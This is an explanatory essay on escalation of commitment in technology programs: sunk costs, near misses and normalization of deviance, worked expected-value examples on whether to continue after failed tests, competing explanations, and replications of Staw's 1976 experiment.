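# Escalation of Commitment in Technology Programs After Repeated Warning Incidents

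## What escalation of commitment means and when persistence is a mistake

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing or unsafe. The psychologist Barry Staw brought the idea into management research in 1976, and others have since studied it in bank lending, software projects, hiring and professional sport. De-escalation, its opposite, means stopping, pausing, shrinking or redirecting the work in response to such evidence. In technology programs the evidence is often a warning incident, which is an accident, near miss, test result or internal report that should lower confidence in the program's safety or success.

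Drummond (2015), in the lecture *Knee deep in the big muddy*, sets four conditions for escalation: people have invested significant resources, feedback increasingly suggests that the venture will disappoint them, they can quit or persist, and they do not know how either choice will turn out. The last condition is what makes these decisions hard. Kelly and Milkman, in the encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, reserve the term for cases where objective evidence shows that continuing is unwise, and they note that putting more money into a failing investment is often the best choice. Drummond's broader definition suits programs still under way because it leaves open whether continuing is a mistake, which is usually what people dispute.

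A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give the example of two friends with tickets to a football game. One won his ticket in a radio contest and the other paid $12. When a blizzard begins, the winner decides to stay home, but his friend insists on going to avoid wasting the $12. The money is gone whether or not he goes. Standard economic advice is to compare only the costs and benefits still to come.

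A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through chance or a late intervention. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes it as an almost complete chain of events, in which one more event would have caused an accident. The academy also calls such events inherently ambiguous. Two competent engineers can draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss, because its occurrence is evidence of danger and the absence of an accident is evidence of safety.

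Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way people gradually redefine a departure from a safety standard as acceptable because no disaster has followed. Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan first thought managers had knowingly broken rules, but found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. Engineers had repeatedly fixed a problem with the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes a passage from Vaughan's book in which managers and engineers came to share an interpretation of the evidence that let them "carry on as if nothing was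 wrong". AHRQ (2005), a US health research agency, describes the same habit as minimizing, explaining away or dismissing unwanted test results, which sounds more deliberate than Vaughan's account.

Escalation concerns a decision to continue, while normalization concerns how people come to interpret a warning. Managers can escalate without normalizing the warning if they recognize the danger but continue for money or pride. But the two often reinforce each other. Once O-ring damage counts as ordinary, managers need no special argument for the next launch, and each safe return makes the damage seem more ordinary.

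### A worked example

Suppose a company has spent $400m on a new product and needs $100m more to finish it. If the design is sound, the product will bring in $300m. If the design has a fatal flaw, it will bring in nothing. The engineers put the chance of a sound design at 50%, so the expected revenue is $150m. Subtracting the remaining $100m of spending gives finishing an expected value of $50m, compared with zero for stopping, so the company should finish.

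Even if everything works, it will have spent $500m to earn $300m. Nobody should have started the program on those terms, but that doesn't settle whether to finish it.

Now the product fails a test. Suppose flawed designs fail this test 60% of the time and sound ones 20%. Among 100 such programs, 50 with sound designs and 50 with flawed ones, 10 of the sound designs and 30 of the flawed ones will fail. Only 10 of the 40 programs that get this warning have a sound design, so the chance of success has dropped to 25%, and finishing is worth $75m minus $100m, or −$25m.

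A second, independent warning of the same strength leaves two sound designs and 18 flawed ones, so the chance that the design is sound is 10%. Finishing means spending $100m for a 10% chance of winning $300m, which is an expected loss of $70m. To break even, the company would need a one in three chance.

The answers would be the same if the company had spent $4m or $4bn instead of $400m. In practice, though, past spending can inflate the estimated chance of success. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane when a rival already had a better one. Those who read that the project was 90% complete gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, and those who read that it had not yet begun gave it 34%. In the example here, seven points are worth $21m, enough to make a program with a 28% chance of success look worth finishing when it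 is not.

The company could also investigate before spending the $100m. Suppose a $10m investigation would show for certain whether the design is sound. If there is a 25% chance that it is, the company has that chance of making $200m, and otherwise it quits and loses only the fee. The expected gain is a quarter of $200m minus the $10m fee, or $40m, which is better than either continuing without the investigation or quitting now.

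| Evidence so far | Chance of success | Finish now | Investigate, then decide | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50% | +$50m | +$90m | $0 |
| One warning | 25% | −$25m | +$40m | $0 |
| Two independent warnings | 10% | −$70m | +$10m | $0 |

With these numbers, the investigation is the best choice whenever the chance of success is between 5% and 90%, so the company should have paid for it before the first warning. If the investigation gave the wrong answer one time in five, its value after one warning would fall from $40m to $15m, but it would still be the best choice. Pausing would not be worthwhile if it cost the company another $50m in lost sales.

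Drummond describes two investigations of this kind. When TAURUS, a large computer project at the London Stock Exchange, stalled, the chief executive brought in independent consultants. They found that three years into construction, nobody had designed the operating system. At Denver's new airport, where an automated baggage system was holding up the opening, engineers isolated one loop of track and ran it under a working load. Conveyor belts jammed and baggage cars crashed. The airport fell back on a semi-automated system, which was enough to give the city the working airport it needed.

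### What changes the answer

The second warning counted in full only because it was independent of the first. If both test failures came from the same badly wired test rig, the second adds no information and the chance of success stays at 25%. The company should not simply finish this program in either case, but for a more promising program, whether the warnings are independent can change the decision. If the program starts with an 80% chance of success, one warning lowers it to 57%, and finishing is still worth about $71m. Two independent warnings lower it to 31%, and finishing loses about $8m.

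People can also underestimate risk when safeguards can fail from the same cause. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 uses will fail together once in 10,000 uses if their failures are independent, but as often as once in 100 if a single fault disables both. The National Academy of Engineering warns that formal risk models can wrongly assume independence, and recommends checking them against records of minor incidents. If two faults occur together more often than the model predicts, its risk estimate is too low.

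Next, suppose the managers treat the failed test as uninformative because products routinely fail it. They leave the chance that the design is sound at 50% and value finishing at +$50m, when a correct reading of the test gives −$25m. They have rightly ignored the $400m already spent, and their arithmetic is correct, but they have misread the warning. This is how normalization produces escalation among people who would never knowingly fund a losing project. If they go further and take a survived near miss as a sign of strength, twice as likely with a sound design as with a flawed one, the chance rises to 67% and finishing appears to be worth $100m. The managers are right to disregard the failed test if sound designs fail it as often as flawed ones, but they need records of how sound designs perform to establish that.

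The calculations so far also include only the company's money. Suppose a flawed product would do $200m of uncompensated harm to people outside the company. At a 50% chance of success, finishing is still worth $50m to the company, but including the outsiders' expected loss of $100m brings the total to −$50m. The break-even chance of success rises from 33% to 60%. Investigating also becomes more worthwhile, because it catches the flaw before it hurts anyone. At a 95% chance of success, investigating would leave the company slightly worse off but the company and outsiders together better off.

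Quitting may also cost money, and unlike a sunk cost, that cost should count in the decision. Drummond notes that the consulting firm Accenture faced possible penalties of about £1bn, later reduced to about £650m, when it left a project to build electronic records for Britain's National Health Service. If quitting cost the company in the example $30m, finishing after one warning (−$25m) would be slightly better than quitting, but investigating first would still be better than both.

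### Stopping too late and stopping too early

An organization responding to warnings can stop too late, wasting money or hurting people after the evidence no longer supports continuing, or it can stop too early and abandon something that would have worked. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. An organization that halts for every anomaly will be overwhelmed by false alarms, and its staff will come to see reporting as pointless.

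The second error gets less attention, partly because nobody sees the product that would have resulted. Drummond explains that a budget limit can cause this error. In experiments, people tend to cut investment as a project reaches its limit, even though an exhausted budget doesn't by itself show whether the project is worth finishing. A company that had capped the program described above at $400m, and stopped at the cap before any warning arrived, would give up an expected $50m.

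McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that reacting to sunk costs is rational in many situations, because past spending can carry information, because reputations are at stake, or because money and time are limited. For instance, a firm that has spent most of its funds may not be able to afford to start again on a better idea. These reasons concern the future, so the calculation above can include them and still leave out the $400m.

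Stories in which persistence succeeded are weaker support. Drummond tells of an oil search in Libya that had failed for seven years when the order came to stop. The rig superintendent drilled ten more feet for luck and struck one of the world's largest fields. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) gives the example of Apple's Lisa, a $10,000 computer that failed in 1983 but whose windows, icons and mouse Apple reused in the Macintosh. It concludes that leaders' real task is telling a Lisa from a Concorde. That is fair, but we can tell them apart only because we know how both ended. In Libya, seven years of dry wells were an equally good reason to stop whether or not there was oil under the last ten feet.

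The same caution applies to disasters. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe that people should have seen something coming once it has happened. A related error, outcome bias, is judging the quality of a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). Undergraduates rated the thinking behind medical decisions and gambles more highly when things turned out well, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found the same effect with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. FORRT's online atlas of repeated studies lists their replication as successful in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

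A bad outcome alone does not prove that anyone escalated. Staw raised this problem in 1981. Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action* summarizes his question as whether people really fall into errors of escalation or whether we just attach that label to decisions that turned out badly. In the worked example, finishing a program with a 50% chance of success is a good decision, even though it fails half the time. An investigator who looked only at failed programs would find that 60% of them had failed an earlier test, which sounds damning, but would not learn that 20% of the sound designs had failed it too. To show that continuing was a mistake, an investigator has to establish what the decision-makers knew at the time, how strongly it pointed to a flaw, and what it would have cost to find out more.

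### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments come closest to isolating causes because researchers can change one feature of a decision and hold the rest fixed. However, their stakes are small and their results do not always replicate. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one mixed and one failed replication of Staw's founding experiment. Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, also questioned what the experiments measure, suggesting that earlier participants had faced ambiguous projects rather than failed ones. In Bowen's experiment with 208 students, those who saw the feedback as clear and negative stopped investing.

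Statistical studies of firms examine actual decisions about real money, but they have to rule out ordinary reasons for persisting. Camerer and Weber insisted on this in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, where they re-examined a finding that professional basketball teams stick too long with players they picked early in the draft. They tested several other explanations and still found evidence of escalation.

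Case histories, such as those of drugs and autonomous vehicles, can establish who knew what and when, but not how often warnings lead to disaster, because investigators mostly choose cases that ended badly. Clinical trials are a useful contrast because many set their stopping conditions in advance.

The record of AI developers is the newest, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conditions for normalization are present at these companies, but concedes that the full evidence for it exists only after the failure it predicts. Revisions to a company's safety policies, for example, could reflect either normalization or honest learning. The paper proposes a partial test, which is to check whether the revisions track new safety information, which would suggest learning, or what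 competitors do, which would suggest normalization.

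## Why programs continue after warnings: the competing explanations

When a company keeps funding a program after a failed test, its managers may be defending an earlier choice, gambling to recover a loss, protecting their jobs, or reading the evidence correctly. An outsider sees continued funding in every case, and can distinguish these explanations only when something changes, such as the manager, the clarity of the bad news, or the behavior of rivals. The explanations also call for different remedies, since replacing the manager does no good if the evidence favors continuing.

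### Defending an earlier choice

For *Full-Cycle Micro-Organizational Behavior Research*, Chatman and Flynn (2005) interviewed Staw about the origins of his theory of escalation. As a graduate student, he had watched two US presidents send more troops to Vietnam as the war worsened, and his father had spent nearly all his savings trying to rescue a chain of discount stores in southern California.

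Staw's first explanation was self-justification. When a project she chose goes badly, a manager who thinks of herself as competent feels a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. She can relieve it by admitting a mistake or by investing more, because a recovery would show that her original choice was right. According to Kelly and Milkman, the same motive leads her to look for evidence that supports her choice, give it too much weight, and blame setbacks on events nobody could have foreseen, such as a recession.

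If self-justification is the cause, people who chose a failing project should put more into it than people who inherited it, even when both groups have the same information and the same money at stake. This comparison is harder to make outside the laboratory, because the person who chose a project may also know more about it. A founder who persists where a successor would quit might be protecting her pride, or she might correctly judge that the project can still succeed.

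### Losses and unfinished work

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and they will take greater risks to escape a loss than to obtain a gain. In 1986, Glen Whyte used the theory to reinterpret escalation. A manager whose project is failing can accept a sure loss by quitting or gamble on recovering it by continuing, and she may gamble even if she had no part in choosing the project.

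Kelly and Milkman discuss escalation of commitment under loss aversion, the finding that losing $1,000 hurts more than gaining $1,000 pleases. But when continuing and stopping are both likely to end in a loss, the diminishing pain of each further loss matters more.

The company in the earlier example shows how large the effect could be. It has spent $400m, needs $100m to finish, and will take in $300m if the design is sound. Measured from the start of the program, quitting loses $400m, while finishing loses $200m if the design is sound and $500m if it is flawed. Suppose the pain of a loss grows with its square root, so that a loss four times as large hurts twice as much. The managers will then finish if the chance of success is above 29%, which is only slightly below the true break-even point of 33%. After one warning, when the chance is 25%, even these managers would quit.

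If a sound design would instead bring in $500m, enough to recover everything, the true break-even chance of success falls to 20%, but these managers would gamble on anything above 11%. Risk-seeking should therefore be most dangerous where one success would wipe out the whole loss. A new manager might escape this temptation, but only if she counts gains and losses from the day she arrives rather than treating her predecessor's $400m loss as her own.

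A company may also keep funding a project simply because it is nearly finished. Kelly and Milkman call this goal substitution: as the end approaches, people begin to pursue completion instead of profit or whatever else the project was for. Persisting near the end can also be sound, because little remains to be spent. If the company needed only $20m more, finishing would be worth an expected $10m even after two warnings had cut the chance of success to 10%. To detect goal substitution, a researcher has to compare projects with the same amount left to spend, one half complete and the other 90% complete. People who care only about future costs and benefits will treat the two alike.

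### Careers and concealed bad news

In economics, agency theory describes what happens when one person acts for another but knows more and wants something different. In a hypothetical case, a manager will lose her job if the program stops and keep her salary for another year if it continues. After two warnings, finishing the program would cost the company an expected $70m, but she would still benefit. She has judged the odds correctly, but to keep the program going she has to prevent the owners from learning them.

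Staw came close to this view in 1979. *Escalation of commitment behaviour* (Rice, 2010), a history of the research, describes Staw's work with F. V. Fox on the "trapped administrator", who stands to lose politically if a program fails. This administrator persists to convince other people, not herself, and is more likely to do so if her job is insecure or if she pushed the program through against opposition. Her subordinates have similar worries, and they soften bad reports before passing them up, partly because managers often attack the source. *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects* (Desai and Chulkov) divides theories of escalation in computing projects into rational and irrational ones, but agency problems don't fit neatly into either group, because persisting is rational for the manager but wasteful for the company.

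A self-justifying manager believes her own optimistic report, while a manager with an agency problem does not, and private messages may reveal which kind of manager wrote it. The two problems also need different remedies. Letting owners see the raw test results removes the advantage a manager with an agency problem has from knowing more than they do, but a self-justifying manager will sincerely explain those results away.

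Staw and Ross recommended remedies for both. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) lists them: replace the original decision-maker partway through or give later decisions to someone else, tell competent managers that a failed decision was reasonable when they made it, and reward honest reporting as much as success. The paper's test with 123 employees of an engineering firm found conditional support for having different people make the earlier and later decisions, but none for reassuring managers about the failed one.

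### From one manager to a whole organization

By the mid-1980s, Staw no longer thought one mechanism was enough to explain escalation. He and Jerry Ross sorted its causes into four groups and proposed that these take effect in sequence.

Project causes come first. On a large construction or defense program, years of spending precede any return, so early losses look normal, and cancelling may be expensive and leave little to sell. Psychological causes such as self-justification follow. Social causes come next, as outsiders begin to identify the manager with the project and she hopes for the admiration people give to leaders who hold on through bad times and win. Structural causes come last, when employees, suppliers and politicians may depend on the project and the organization may regard it as part of its identity. Rice gives Staw's example of Pan Am, which sold its profitable hotels and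 real estate and kept the airline that bore its name.

If the order is right, the timing of a remedy matters. Replacing the manager could work early on, when the project depends on her, but would help much less later, when the project has supporters throughout the organization and outside it.

Staw and Ross looked for this sequence of stages in two histories, the Expo 86 world's fair in Vancouver and the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island. Ross and Staw (1993) recount in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* that Shoreham's estimated cost rose from $75m in 1966 to over $5bn 23 years later, and that the Long Island Lighting Company abandoned the plant before it operated. They concluded that the case supported a model of stages over time. Chatman and Flynn call the support from the two cases strong, but Rice points out that Shoreham did not entirely fit the model. By 1997 Staw was calling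 such sequences a "useful conceptual tool rather than an accurate representation of reality".

Staw replaced the sequence with a model in which the forces add up, and a program continues as long as their combined strength at least matches that of the bad news. This is more realistic but harder to refute than the older model, which was probably wrong but did rule out some outcomes. Under Staw's model, any program that survived must have had enough support, and an analyst who can choose among a dozen forces in any order will always find some.

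### Normalization of deviance

In most of these accounts, somebody knows that the program is in trouble, but in Vaughan's, possibly nobody does. She based her theory on the Challenger launch. As Barkett and colleagues retell it, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued the night before against launching in freezing weather, but by then people urging caution had to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas NASA had previously required proof that it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

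That reversal changed what Barkett and colleagues call the burden of proof, the rule, written or not, about whether a program must be shown to be safe before it continues or dangerous before it stops. This rule alone can decide the outcome. Suppose managers must be 90% sure that a design is sound before they continue. The program in the example stops, because confidence in its design is only 25% after the failed test. If managers must instead be 90% sure that the design is flawed before they stop, the same program continues on the same evidence. The rule can change without anyone announcing it. Production pressure, the push to meet schedules and sales targets, makes each safety check look like a delay, so the person who asks for one has to justify it.

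Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure keeps information from the people who could act on it, even when nobody is concealing anything. The more promising program described earlier began with an 80% chance of success. Suppose its hardware and software teams each see one independent warning. Each team correctly puts the chance at 57% and carries on. Anyone who knew of both warnings would put it at 31% and stop, but the teams report to different managers and nobody learns of both.

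Barkett and colleagues' account of normalization also includes the erosion of independent oversight as regulators and the companies they supervise grow used to working together. They contrast normalization with the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which a manager knows that a rule matters and breaks it for profit. Private notes in which managers call the danger serious would support the calculator explanation. If managers had normalized the danger, the written standard should loosen a little after each safe outcome, and an accident should surprise them. Promoting a new manager from within should change little, because she learned the same standard as everyone else, while an outsider might object at once.

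The evidence for normalization of deviance is largely qualitative. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues say the review found consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry, and they infer that the dynamics occur in any organization that manages risk under competition. But the result could also mean that normalization is easy to find. People relax rules in most workplaces, and investigators mostly apply the concept after a disaster, when they know which relaxed rule to look for. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own cases.

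Relaxing a limit is also sometimes correct. Engineers may set a limit before they have any data and later learn that it was stricter than necessary. A critic can call a change deviance only if the original standard was sound, and new technologies may not have a sound standard. Barkett and colleagues make this point about AI, where current industry practice becomes the baseline. A fairer test would be to record each departure from a rule, and the reason for it, before anyone knows the outcome.

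### What a record without incidents proves

Safe outcomes reinforce normalization, so it matters how much evidence of safety they provide. A period without a disaster is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.

Let p be the chance of a disaster on each run, and suppose that the runs are independent. The chance of getting through n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so long a quiet record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

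(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n.

After 300 uneventful runs, the upper bound on the risk per run is about 1%. A program with that risk would still get through 300 runs unharmed about one time in 20. The true risk may be far lower. The record rules out large risks, since a program with a 5% risk per run would have only about one chance in five million of getting through 300 runs unharmed.

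A 1% risk of disaster that seems tolerable in testing would lead to about 10,000 disasters if customers ran the product a million times. The company would need three million runs without a disaster to bring the upper bound on that risk down to one in a million.

The bound also applies only if future runs resemble past ones. If engineers change the product substantially after run 250, only the last 50 runs test the new version, and the bound rises to about 6%. Colder weather or less careful users can have the same effect. A manager who cites 300 successful runs may be relying mostly on tests of an earlier version.

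### The case for continuing

If continuing was the right decision, no theory of bias is needed to explain it. The ambiguity that Bowen saw in the early experiments is also common in practice. Managers seldom learn outright that a project has failed. They see sales below forecast or an odd test result, which they might also see in a good project that is running late. In Bowen's view, a manager who continues on such evidence faces a dilemma and has not necessarily made an error. Participants in Bowen's experiment reinvested less when they had a standard to judge by and saw results as falling below it. *The effects of feedback equivocality on escalation of commitment* (Hantula and Bragger, 1999) later reported that people escalated after ambiguous feedback but not after clear feedback.

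A single ambiguous warning should change little. Suppose sound designs fail a certain test 40% of the time and flawed ones 45%. One failure lowers the chance that the design is sound from 50% to 47%, and finishing is still worth about $41m. But weak warnings add up if they are independent. After six failures, the chance is 33%, just under the break-even point. Someone who judges each failure separately, starting from 50% every time, will dismiss the sixth as easily as the first.

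If ambiguity alone explained why people continue a project, those who chose it and those who inherited it would persist equally on the same evidence. A difference between the two groups would mean that something else, such as self-justification, also contributes.

Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, broaden the defense by arguing that managers should weigh the benefits and costs of completing a project against those of stopping it. Penalties like those Accenture faced therefore count in favor of finishing. When the two sides balance, Bowen and Radzicki expect the project to continue, because work goes on while the managers hesitate.

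Bowen and Radzicki's main example is Expo 86. Staw and Ross had treated the fair as a model case of escalation because it grew from a $78m project with virtually no deficit to a $1.5bn project with a projected deficit of $311m. Bowen and Radzicki answer that the deficit measured only the gap between operating revenue and operating costs. A consultant had estimated that the larger fair would generate $2.8bn of economic activity in British Columbia and $572m in federal and provincial taxes. Planners who believed those figures had a reason to accept the deficit.

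The fair also shows how continuing can start as a mistake and become the right decision. In April 1984 its chairman, Jim Pattison, recommended cancelling unless the construction unions quickly accepted a settlement. He put the write-off at about $80m, compared with about $950m if the fair struggled on to the end of 1985. By the summer of 1985, a newspaper headline described the fair as being as costly to kill as to save. Even if it should have been cancelled in 1984, finishing it may have been the better choice a year later.

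This defense can excuse too much. Economic activity is not profit, and British Columbia's premier told Bowen and Radzicki that he had never tried to calculate the benefits. He said of the confidence that the fair restored, "You can't put a price on that." If managers can add unpriced benefits after each warning, they can justify any program, so they should write down the benefits they expect before the bad news arrives. Bowen and Radzicki also count money already spent as a cost of stopping, which distorts the comparison unless the same money also counts as a cost of finishing. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, an earlier simulation by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), produced escalation without any decision error. This shows that escalation does not require errors, but not that real managers avoid them.

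Continuing can also provide information, as the separate investigation did in the earlier example. Suppose the company can spend the last $100m in two stages: $30m on a prototype that will reveal any flaw, then $70m to finish if there is none. Economists call the value of being able to decide later "option value". After one warning, the company has a 25% chance of going on to earn $230m, so the first stage has an expected value of $57.5m minus $30m, or $27.5m. After two warnings, the first stage has an expected loss of $7m, so the company should quit.

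Managers who continue in order to buy information should want the prototype to be a hard test, and they should stop if it fails. If they choose an easy test, or ask for another $30m after the prototype fails, they are probably not buying information. Rice notes that Staw and Ross saw this danger in 1978. They warned that funding a project in steps, which ought to limit losses, could become one of the most expensive ways of making policy, because managers keep adding resources to justify what they have already spent.

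Competition gives companies another argument for continuing. Suppose five equally risky companies share a market, and the customers of any company that leaves move to the other four. A company that stops alone loses all of its revenue, and the public faces the same danger as before. If its rivals were less careful, the danger would increase.

This argument is serious where its assumptions hold, but it does not apply to a flaw that only one company's product has. It is also weaker if customers wait instead of switching, or if rivals take the halt as a warning about their own products. If all five companies make the argument, all of them continue, even though each might prefer that all stop. A company that makes the argument sincerely should welcome a rule that binds everyone, and it needs another reason to continue once its rivals have stopped. Staw listed competition among the social causes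 of escalation, since people will sometimes accept a loss to beat or punish an opponent even when they gain nothing else.

### What a change of manager would reveal

Companies change managers often and keep records of it, so researchers can check whether a program's funding changes as well. Kelly and Milkman cite research finding that turnover among bank executives predicted a retreat from problem loans. Self-justification and career incentives both predict that pattern. A new manager may also have a selfish reason to stop even a good program, because people will blame her predecessor for any failure she declares in her first months and blame her for later ones. Researchers therefore need more than one observation to separate the explanations.

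| Explanation | What a new manager should do | What should happen after clear bad news | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Stop sooner, if she had no part in the original choice | Investment may rise while recovery still seems possible | People who inherited the project persist as much as those who chose it |
| Risk-seeking over losses | Stop sooner only if she does not feel the old losses as her own | Managers gamble if a win could recover the loss | Presenting the same choice as a gain changes nothing |
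| Pull of completion | Continue, if she also comes to care mainly about finishing | Managers resist stopping more as the end approaches | With equal sums left to spend, people treat half-finished and nearly finished projects alike |
| Career incentives | Stop early, while she can still blame her predecessor | Managers hide or soften the news | Managers persist as much when stopping would not hurt them |
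| Structural support | Continue, if the project is old and has many dependents | Supporters inside and outside resist closure | The project ends quickly despite strong supporters |
| Normalization | Continue if she rose from within, perhaps object if she came from outside | People reinterpret the result as acceptable | Private records show that they recognized the danger |
| Ambiguous evidence | Continue, since she sees the same evidence | Managers stop | People persist after clear failure |
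| Option value | Continue until the next informative test | Managers stop unless another test is worth its price | Managers avoid revealing tests or ignore the results |
| Competition | Continue while rivals do | Managers continue unless rivals also stop | The company carries on after its rivals have stopped |

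## Laboratory experiments on persistence after bad results

In 1976, Staw tested his self-justification theory with 240 business students, some of whom chose a project while others inherited it. Researchers have repeated and adapted the experiment ever since.

### Staw's experiment

Each student played a senior finance executive at a company whose earnings were falling. The directors had decided to put an extra $10m into research and development at one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some students chose the division themselves and wrote a short defense of their choice. Others learned that a different executive had already chosen.

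The students then saw five more years of results. In some versions the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept losing money, and in the rest the reverse had happened. Finally, the students had another $20m to divide between the two divisions as they liked. Staw measured how much of it went to the division that had received the first $10m. The averages were roughly these:

| Who made the first choice | Chosen division recovered | Chosen division kept losing money |
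|---|---|---|
| The student | $9m | $13m |
| Another executive | $8.5m | $9.5m |

Bad results raised the average allocation by about $4m among students who had made the first choice and by about $1m among those who had inherited it. Staw's claim rests on this difference, which statisticians call an interaction because the effect of bad results depends on who made the first choice. Both groups saw the same figures and the same $10m already spent, so neither the evidence nor the sunk cost can explain why students who had made the choice reacted so much more strongly.

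The individual averages are much less informative. An even split would have been $10m. Students who inherited a failing division gave it slightly less than that, and those who inherited a recovered division gave it even less. A student could reasonably think that a division in trouble needs research money more than a healthy one does, and nothing in the task shows otherwise. Bowen made a similar criticism of the early experiments.

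### Attempts to repeat it

Other researchers have had trouble getting the same result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran only the condition in which people had chosen the failing division themselves, and saw no escalation. Some participants cut the division's funding and others divided the money about evenly. The experiment could not measure the effect of responsibility because it had no group that had inherited the choice of division, but an even split is well below the $13m in Staw's experiment.

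*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reported on 257 undergraduates. Responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but people sometimes escalated without either, which makes it hard to treat self-justification as the only cause.

In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) report a more thorough failure to replicate Staw's result. They translated his task into Polish and recruited 425 people by word of mouth, on social media and through a paid online panel. They had no attention check, so they excluded anyone who took less than 200 seconds or more than 3,000. The remaining 365 participants allocated about the same amount whether or not they had made the first choice. Responsibility for that choice also made no detectable difference to how they reacted to bad results (p = 0.70, where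 the usual threshold is below 0.05).

The Polish participants gave more money to the chosen division when it had succeeded, whereas Staw's students gave more after failure. Białek and colleagues nevertheless call their result consistent with Staw's. The two groups may have understood the task differently, with the Americans trying to repair a weak division and the Poles backing a strong one. Boredom is a less likely explanation, since only 40 people took the easy option of splitting the money equally.

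Staw also asked the students who made the first choice to justify it in writing. Białek and colleagues left this step out because it might affect people's memory of the information as well as their commitment. This made their test cleaner, but it may have removed part of what produced Staw's effect, because someone who has just defended a choice in writing has more to live up to than someone who has only picked an option.

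Sample size is a smaller concern. Białek and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, but that calculation applies to a comparison between two halves of the sample. An interaction compares four groups, here of about 91 people each, and would need to be about 0.6 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. The study could have missed a weak responsibility effect, but it had a good chance of detecting one as large as Staw's.

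The latest replication attempt is more favorable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reports partial support for his findings. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to settle on a convenient exclusion rule afterwards.

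Staw reported that people invested more when they were responsible for the initial decision, more when results were bad, and most when both were true. His self-justification theory depends on the combined effect. If only the effect of responsibility is real, people favor their own choices even when these are going well, which looks more like attachment than self-justification. If only the effect of bad results is real, people put more into failing projects whoever started them, as prospect theory would predict.

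Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, adapted the experiment to the standard rules of experimental economics, where participants normally earn money according to their decisions. They separated bad news from financial loss, because news can be disappointing without anyone losing money. People reacted differently to bad news when it came with a loss and when they had made the original investment themselves. This suggests that responsibility can matter under stricter conditions, and that experiments without a loss may miss its effect.

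Results from other replications are equally mixed. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that did not find it in a marketing task, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. After fifty years, the responsibility effect seems real in some settings but too inconsistent to assume in any particular company.

### People may simply prefer what they chose

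Even where the effect appears, it may not come from self-justification. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey point out that people who make the first choice usually pick the option they like better, while only some of those who inherit a choice would have made it themselves. Randomly assigning who gets to choose therefore cannot make the two groups like their projects equally.

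Suppose every student gives $12m to the division they think is better and $8m to the other, regardless of who made the first choice. Students who made that choice will give the division they chose an average of $12m. Students who inherited the choice will give the division chosen for them an average of $10m if they are evenly split on which division is better. The $2m difference would look like an effect of responsibility, even though no student was defending an earlier decision.

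In this example, the gap is the same after good results as after bad ones, so the example does not yet explain Staw's interaction. To explain it, prior preferences would have to matter more when results are bad. They might, since people have less to disagree about once a division has returned to profit.

To test whether people persist with a project because they chose it or because they prefer it, researchers can ask people who inherit a project which option they would have picked. If those who agree with the original choice persist as much as those who made it, preference is enough to explain the effect. If the same were true in a company, a new manager who had always liked the project would be no safeguard against escalation, and the owners would need someone who had doubted it from the start.

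### Money already spent

Staw gave every student the same $10m sunk cost, so his experiment cannot show whether people persist more when they have spent more. Other experiments vary the amount. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combines the results of many studies in a meta-analysis of the causes of escalation that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years. Sunk cost is only one of these causes, but it has a large literature of its own.

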